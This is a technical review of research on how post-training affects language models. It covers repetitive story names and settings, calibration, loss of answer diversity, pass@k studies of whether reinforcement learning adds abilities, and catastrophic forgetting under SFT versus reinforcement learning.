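*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

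These words are rare in human writing. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but 2.7 times in a collection of recent novels and 4.0 times in the fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data. It occurred 52.7 times per million words in the stories from Olmo 3's post-training data.

Hamilton and Mimno found that 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that post-training data contained at least one of the 11 words. These stories made up 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. They are the likely source of the pattern in Olmo 3, but the evidence comes from counting words. The researchers did not retrain the model without the stories to see whether the pattern disappeared, and they could not examine the other three companies' data.

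Frequency alone cannot explain how about 4% of the training stories came to dominate the output. The researchers suggest that alignment may favour these stories because they are safe, whereas much of the other fiction uses copyrighted characters or adult content. Under the reweighting formula, this preference need not be strong. If a reference model wrote stories with these words 3.9% of the time, a reward advantage of about 0.26 would raise the share to 88% at β = 0.05. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because Olmo 3's training did not follow the formula exactly and most real requests for stories contain more detail than "Write a story".

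When stock names are banned, models start repeating other names instead. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, for which they generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. When the models were given a list of forbidden names, the share of names found among real people also fell by more than half. Jang and colleagues saw the same thing with random numbers. After being told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of its replies.

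A more successful method makes the model write the story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names. A program chooses among the sets, penalising names that have already appeared often. This cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Without the penalty, the placeholders and the choice among several sets still reduced repetition by 89% on average. Adding the penalty brought the reduction to 95%. The method doesn't reduce how often lighthouses appear in the stories.

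### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.70 should be correct. The probability can come from the model's token probabilities, from how often an answer appears in repeated samples, or from a number in the model's reply.

GPT-4 is the best-known example of post-training harming calibration. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were correct rose from 0.007 in the base version to 0.074 in the post-trained version.

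Training for correct answers can make a model's answers less varied even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a base model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B 0.30 on each of them. If A is correct for 70% of the questions and B for the rest, the model is perfectly calibrated. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.1, the reweighting formula raises the probability of A to 99%. The model is now right about 70% of the time, up from 58%, but it is overconfident, because it gives 99% probability to an answer that is correct only 70% of the time.

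On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's repeated answers were much more consistent than the base model's but no more accurate. The distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.08 in Think, while accuracy went from 10.0% to 8.6%. For both models, taking the most common of 16 answers gave a lower score than taking a single answer. On GSM8K, by contrast, Think's consistent answers were usually right. Agreement between samples is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless someone has checked how well the two match on similar questions.

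A model's stated probabilities may stay more accurate than the frequencies of its sampled answers, since it can answer A every time and still say that it is 70% sure. The survey results of Jang and colleagues are consistent with this, because GPT-4o's stated estimates were much closer to the real distributions than its sampled answers were. However, those estimates were of how many people hold an opinion, and a model could be good at that but bad at judging whether its own answers are correct.

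### When less variety is a gain

Less variety usually helps when a question has one right answer and the model is likely to find it. It does harm when the model settles on a misconception, or when many people ask for ideas and get the same one. The effect is harder to judge for questions about values. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, while an AI judge preferred its replies in 94% of comparisons. They could not tell from their measures which views had disappeared.

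Since the right amount of variety depends on the prompt, Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers set it. For prompts with several reasonable perspectives, the developer specifies what share of replies should express each one. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model close to those shares. Compared with RLHF alone, the optimal model changes the total probability of each perspective but keeps the relative probabilities of the replies within it.

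In the experiments, another language model classified each reply by its perspective. Training improved the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the balance of views on another closer to the chosen target. Developers still have to decide what share each perspective should get, and they could arrive at different targets by using a public survey, an even split or the base model's own proportions.

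## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

When a model's answers become less varied, it may solve fewer problems over many attempts even though each attempt is more likely to succeed. Researchers therefore study what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does by comparing the base and trained models over many attempts. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should solve everything the trained model solves, given enough attempts. If it also adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses in any practical number of attempts.

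### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A test score is the average success rate over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.05, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0. The average rises from 0.275 to 0.475, even though the model can no longer solve the second problem.

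| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.666 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it with three attempts because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

A model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a success rate of about 0.3% on it, so "unsolvable" in these studies means unsolved in a stated number of attempts. Pass@k also doesn't measure whether anyone could pick out the correct answer among the k attempts. A high pass@1,024 is useful for code with good tests, but much less useful for a question whose answer nobody can check.

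### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with one from Llama 3.1. RLVR started from base models in mathematics, but from models that had already had some post-training in code and image problems. The researchers took up to 1,024 samples per problem.

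The trained models led at k = 1 in all three areas, but the base models generally overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

The table shows how scores changed during one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems that were not in the training data.

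| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. A large loss of coverage is not inevitable, though. When the researchers compared six training algorithms on these problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the algorithms slightly beat the base model.

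The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability per token, though this check covered only two problems. The trained model regained only a little of the lost coverage when its temperature was raised until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's.

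By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k tested.

### RLVR amplifies patterns from pretraining

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. It included three sets of worked mathematics solutions in recognisably different formats, two using code and one using ordinary language. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

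A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to one of the code formats during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some solutions in ordinary language and reached a similar pass@1, and its pass@64 did not fall.

Training usually led the model to use the format that gave the most accurate answers, even when another format was more common at first. In one case, a format rose from 28% of answers to nearly all of them, although another had started at 62%. When the researchers doubled the amount of the second format in the pretraining data, the model settled on that format instead and became less accurate. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K also improved results on harder tests, so the models had learned more than a preference for one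 format.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, using greedy decoding, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample. In another experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting mistakes.

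### Were the base models just guessing?

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, and the risk grows with k, the number of answers sampled per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

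Deciding what counts as valid is sometimes hard. In one of the base model's AIME solutions that the paper presents as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then uses 805 where the correct figure is 905. The method is sound, but the model reaches the right answer, 73, partly by luck, because the two mistakes cancel.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which RLVR looked better when the scoring took the reasoning into account. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the starting models also overtook the trained ones on code, where it is very hard to pass every test by accident.

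### How small changes add up over a long solution

Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.80. It would complete the solution about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.98, the model succeeds about 13% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and training made each one only about 1.23 times as likely, but the complete solution went from practically impossible to fairly common. The reweighting formula allows a change this large when a correct answer earns 1 more reward than a wrong one and β is about 0.05.

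At first, the model would almost never solve the 100-step problem, but it can learn from shorter ones. The base model solves a ten-step problem about 11% of the time, so a group of eight samples has a 60% chance of including a success. Rewarding these successes makes the steps more reliable, and this can carry over to longer problems because the same weights produce the steps in both. Real models can also correct their mistakes, so their success rate falls a little more slowly with length than in this example.

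Reinforcement learning can reweight steps the model already takes and still produce solutions that the base model would never complete in practice. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities makes sense only if we specify the base model's starting point. It distinguishes whether the model ever completes a correct solution from whether it has the component skills. In its experiments, rewarding final answers helped only models that already reached some correct solutions, and having the component skills was not enough. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), frequent, accurate rewards for intermediate steps can teach a model behaviour that its base version almost never shows.

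### Problems the base model never solves

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this with a puzzle in which a model shortens strings of letters by applying rules. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. They pretrained a model only on single-rule steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward any correctly formatted solution that ended in the right letter.

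The harder problems needed more single-rule steps than the model's 256-token limit allowed. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 samples because it had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. A short training run would have ended before these shortcuts became common, which took about 5,000 rounds.

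SFT on the model's own successful solutions improved results faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps. Reinforcement learning also used the failed solutions, so it could make steps less likely if they appeared more often in failed solutions than in successful ones.

The pretrained model scored zero partly because of the token limit, since it might have solved some of these problems by a longer route. The experiment mainly shows that reinforcement learning can turn several known steps into a new, shorter one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The trained model found solutions within 16 samples that the original model rarely produced in 1,024.

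### Combining skills in new ways

Results on combining skills are mixed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved almost no problems with unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a box that both moves and rotates. Afterward, it solved 60–70% of them. It still solved almost no problems with a new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path.

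In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual skills but little improvement on problems that combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can often join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new strategy.

Training on combined problems helps models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models learned to handle more numbers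 than they had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some deeply nested expressions remained difficult.

### Longer training runs

The 2025 paper *ProRL* argued that RLVR can extend a model's abilities if training continues for long enough. *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on a wide range of tasks. It periodically updated the reference model so that the KL penalty would not hold the model being trained close to its starting point.

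Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two versions of the ProRL model on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 samples per question. Four of the ProRL authors also worked on this study. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the first version scored 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the first version 30%. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested, which is the study's best evidence for new abilities.

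Losses also outnumbered gains in the other RLVR models that Wu and colleagues tested, though sometimes only slightly. One 14-billion-parameter model solved 8 questions that its base model did not, but failed 23 that its base model solved. When they trained the same base model on the same data by SFT and by RLVR, SFT matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all six tests, while RLVR fell below it on four.

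The effect may also depend on whether the model has already been through SFT. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after SFT mainly made existing answers more reliable. However, 32 samples may be too few to show a loss, since some of the crossovers Yue and colleagues found appeared only with hundreds of samples.

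### When losses hide gains

A model can learn to solve new problems even when its overall score falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Most of these gains came early, and the model later lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems.

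One explanation for the losses is continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct and that reflects the true success rate, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

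Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With no correct answers to reward, training made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, because their rewards are equal.

Their final method, which concentrates on these unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, only three more problems out of 30. Gains on the other three tests were between 0 and 0.4 percentage points, so on most tests the method preserved the base model's coverage rather than extending it.

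Another option is to give the model a few solutions to learn from. Cai and colleagues identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve, used SFT to train the model on about 20 solutions in the style of a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also reports pass@k gains at every k up to 256 with a teacher's help. Because the models learned from outside solutions, these results do not show what reinforcement learning could have achieved alone.

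Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest an explanation for why studies disagree. They found that training on hard problems extends a model's abilities most, but that long training on them makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in mathematics, where base models already do well, whereas on unfamiliar tasks there is less to forget. The ProRL results fit this explanation only partly. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, but so were 113 of the 175 that the model no longer solved.

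### Changing the KL penalty

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) argues that the usual KL penalty does too little to stop a model from losing solutions it could already produce. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 0.05 before training and 0.0001 afterwards. It adds almost nothing (−0.0006) to the usual penalty, the reverse KL, because its new probability is so low. It adds 0.31 to the forward KL, so a penalty based on forward KL strongly discourages this loss.

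The proposed method uses the forward KL or a related measure, calculated on samples from the starting model, so training keeps rehearsing what that model could do. In tests on mathematics and database queries, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k and reduced forgetting on other tasks. It protects solutions that the starting model already produces but does not directly help the model find new ones.

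### What is known about frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the experiments used short training runs on a narrow range of problems. In these models, standard RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and the models often lose some rare solutions. RLVR can also help a model find solutions that it could not find in practice before training, especially when it already has the necessary skills and training includes problems it can sometimes solve.

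Much less is known about the strongest models, because outside researchers usually cannot sample from their base versions. When Yue and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS, they pointed to reasoning models that had won medals in international mathematics and programming competitions. Models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The base versions of these models would be very unlikely to produce such proofs in any practical number of attempts, so it would be a mistake to treat the limits found in small models as limits on what post-trained systems can do.

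These achievements don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because developers also use external tools, many attempts at the same problem, SFT on long solutions and learning from other models. A fair test would compare a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts.

Coverage at large k is especially valuable in this kind of work because a proof checker can find one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts may therefore be more useful than one that is more reliable on easier problems but never solves the hard one.

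## Why training on one task lowers performance on others

Training can lower a model's scores on tasks that are not in the training data. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. In one experiment described below, a Llama model gained 9 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and lost an average of 33 points on five other tests. Researchers largely agree that forgetting happens because all tasks share the same weights, but they disagree about why some training runs cause much more of it than others.

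### How an update for one task changes another

Suppose SFT on "cat" as the answer to "Name a good pet" multiplies the probability ratio of "cat" to "dog" by 100, and half of this change in log-odds carries over to the prompt "Which pet barks?" The ratio on that prompt then rises by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. If the model used to answer "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 5%, it now answers "cat" about a third of the time. The training loss doesn't measure this mistake because no training example asks about barking.

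For a small training step, we can estimate the effect on another task from the gradients, the lists of slopes that show how each task's loss changes with each weight. A step of size η on the new task changes the weights by −η × gradient(new), so the loss on the old task changes by about:

change in old loss = −η × ( gradient(old) · gradient(new) )

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Training on the new task also improves performance on the old one if the sum is positive, and lowers it if the sum is negative.

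When a model already does the old task well, the old task's gradient is close to zero, so this estimate is of little use for predicting the damage. The damage then depends on how far the weights move. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small moves, the KL divergence between the model's earlier and later replies to old prompts grows with the square of the distance. Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction therefore makes the divergence about four times as large.

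Luo and colleagues also prove that if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, accuracy on the old task can fall by at most the square root of K/2, where K is the KL divergence on that task's prompts. This limit is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02 nats. It reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so at or above that value it no longer restricts how far accuracy can fall.

Some training examples probably do more damage than others, because SFT makes its largest updates on tokens the model gives low probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to tokens where the model puts most of its probability on a different token. These are common in SFT data but rare in text the model has sampled itself. In a pilot test, the researchers skipped the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (the model's uncertainty about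 the next token), and the model lost less of its general ability.

Even correct examples can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several labels are correct for each input. When the training examples use some correct labels more often than others, SFT learns that imbalance too, which can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Idealised reinforcement learning rewards all the correct labels equally, so correct labels that start out equally likely stay equally likely.

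### Lost knowledge and lost access

A lower score does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge or skill. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a model implicitly guesses which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning skews the guess towards the tasks in the training data. On this account, the output distribution is a mixture:

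P(reply | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, task)

Suppose a model recognises an old task 90% of the time and answers correctly in 80% of those cases, but never answers correctly when it mistakes the task for another. Its accuracy is 72%. If fine-tuning reduces how often it recognises the task to 20%, its accuracy falls to 16%, even though it still answers correctly in 80% of the cases where it recognises the task.

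If this account is right, a prompt that makes the old task easier to recognise should restore performance. Kotha and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a carefully selected prompt can recover what a model seemed to have forgotten. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any ability it brings back must have survived fine-tuning.

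Brief retraining can also test whether a model has lost its knowledge of an old task. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data for one pass and tested it on the other half. This retraining could not have taught it the test answers, so good results would mean that it still had the knowledge. The researchers concluded that the drop in accuracy was not a real loss of knowledge.

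In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied what hides the old facts. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B, and drew the answers for each group from separate lists. For example, people in group A might come from one set of cities and people in group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists.

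Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned many of the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A. Later, it declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of the old facts declined slowly from the start.

This happens because the model processes questions about the same kind of fact in similar ways, so the facts' internal representations overlap. At first, every new example raises the probability of B's answers, and the updates add up to a common shift that also affects group A. Group A's answers keep their order relative to one another but rank below B's. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues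 subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

When OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model, was fine-tuned on new facts about invented people or real products, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed. Recall recovered by itself only with the invented people. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The removal that restored recall of the old facts also lowered recall of the new ones. The experiment covered one small model and simple facts, so the result may not apply to skills such as writing code.

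The measured drop in performance also depends on the type of test. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks at a range of learning rates, which scale the size of each weight update. At the highest rate, scores fell by 20–49 percentage points on tests that require written answers, compared with 3–8 points on tests with fixed options. The model may have kept its knowledge but become worse at producing a suitable reply. However, the written tests also cover different abilities, such as programming and refusing harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

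### SFT and reinforcement learning at equal accuracy

Comparing how much forgetting two training methods cause is fair only if both models have learned the new task equally well, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that SFT and reinforcement learning achieved.

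In one study, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

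In these experiments, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT sharply lowered scores on the other tests. SFT on the chemistry questions produced much the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

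To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd image, so the network could be perfectly accurate with many different output distributions. In one SFT run, every even image had the label 0 and every odd image had the label 1. In reinforcement learning, any label with the correct parity was rewarded.

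The best predictor of forgetting on the clothing images was KL(base, tuned), the forward KL from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and results from SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The reverse KL explained 93%, changes in the weights 34–58%, and changes in the network's internal activity 52–55%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

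In the pet example, the models in the table differ on this measure even though they are equally accurate, each naming a real pet 99% of the time.

| Tuned model | Dog | Cat | Rabbit | Non-answer | KL(base, tuned), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the base model's ratios | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| idealised reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
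| SFT on "cat" alone | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.41 |

Reinforcement learning reweights replies that the model already gives, so it tends to end near the accurate distribution closest to the model's original one. SFT moves towards whatever distribution its examples have. *RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning reaches the closest accurate distribution exactly, but the proof assumes that the model can fit each reweighted distribution almost perfectly. The second row shows how ordinary training steps can fail to reach that distribution, because the probabilities of common answers grow faster than those of rare ones.

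If closeness to the starting model determines how much a model forgets, SFT on labels chosen to preserve that closeness should cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each digit image, the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution kept more of the earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting.

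This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because it changes the labels deliberately instead of relying on a correlation. It doesn't prove that KL divergence causes the forgetting, however. Labels close to the model's own predictions also produce smaller training steps and contradict fewer of its confident predictions, and either effect could reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts earlier abilities.

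### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct replies from a larger Llama model. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general knowledge, SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points without lowering performance on the others.

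Chen and colleagues agreed with *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT and changes the output distribution less, but they found a weaker link between the two. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, one SFT run had a KL divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while another had a higher KL divergence of 48 but lost 28.9 points. They estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples and combined tasks with very different typical values, which may have weakened the correlation.

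The run with the lower KL divergence is also a problem for the theory. Its training data was the starting model's own correct replies. Removing the wrong replies leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged, so according to *RL's Razor* it gives the accurate distribution closest to the starting model's, and SFT on it should cause little forgetting. One possible explanation is that the model moved far past that distribution. Chen and colleagues sampled only five replies per prompt and used a fairly high learning rate, so the model could have put much more probability on those exact replies than the starting model did.

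Forgetting dropped sharply when the model generated a fresh set of replies at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little in most tests. The researchers concluded that on-policy data, meaning replies sampled from the model as it trains, is the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. *RL's Razor* reached the same conclusion after finding that training on wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

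*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) suggests a limit to these claims. In a small experiment, an SFT run and an on-policy run changed the model's outputs by almost exactly the same amount, but the SFT run kept 83% of earlier performance and the on-policy run kept 95%. The experiment used a different measure of distance, so it doesn't directly test KL divergence, but it suggests that the size of a change is not enough to predict its effects.

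Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and the models' earlier abilities deteriorated. They argue that previous studies underestimated the problem because they used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining. They also argue that KL divergence measured on the new task can predict forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar, because forgetting depends on how much the model's replies to old prompts change.

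### Why covering the data can mean forgetting more

SFT can weaken a model's old abilities, even though minimising the forward KL makes the model cover all its training data. The examples cover only the new task, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for dropping replies that matter only on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues simulated this using bell-shaped peaks on a line to represent old knowledge and a new task. When the model could form only one peak, it had to move away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. It lost slightly less of its overlap with the old peak when trained with forward KL (0.64) than with reverse KL (0.70), because forward KL stretched the model's peak across both the old knowledge and the new task.

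The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one already near the old knowledge and one some distance from the new task. With forward KL, the training samples came only from the new task. Training stretched the second peak towards these samples and took probability from the old peak to cover them better, which reduced the model's overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. With reverse KL, the samples came from the model itself, so those from the old peak helped preserve it while the second peak moved towards the new task.

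A language model is closer to the case with two peaks, since it can already do many different things. But when Chen and colleagues placed the new task further away, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. The simulation puts old and new knowledge in one distribution, whereas in a language model they usually belong to different prompts. It shows how training with forward KL can cause more forgetting but does not establish that this happens in real models.

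### The challenge from learning rates

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the reported gap between SFT and on-policy methods comes from the choice of training settings. Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task, but settings that score almost as well can differ greatly in how much the model forgets.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to use software tools. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size (the number of examples per training step) of 64, the model scored 67.35% on the new task, but its average on six earlier abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. Reducing the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 gave a score 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and an average 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. The tool test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a difference of one question.

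A smaller batch helps because training takes more steps per pass through the data. A batch size of 16 gives four times as many steps as a batch size of 64, which can partly make up for each step being smaller.

They also repeated four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. The table shows the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
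|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
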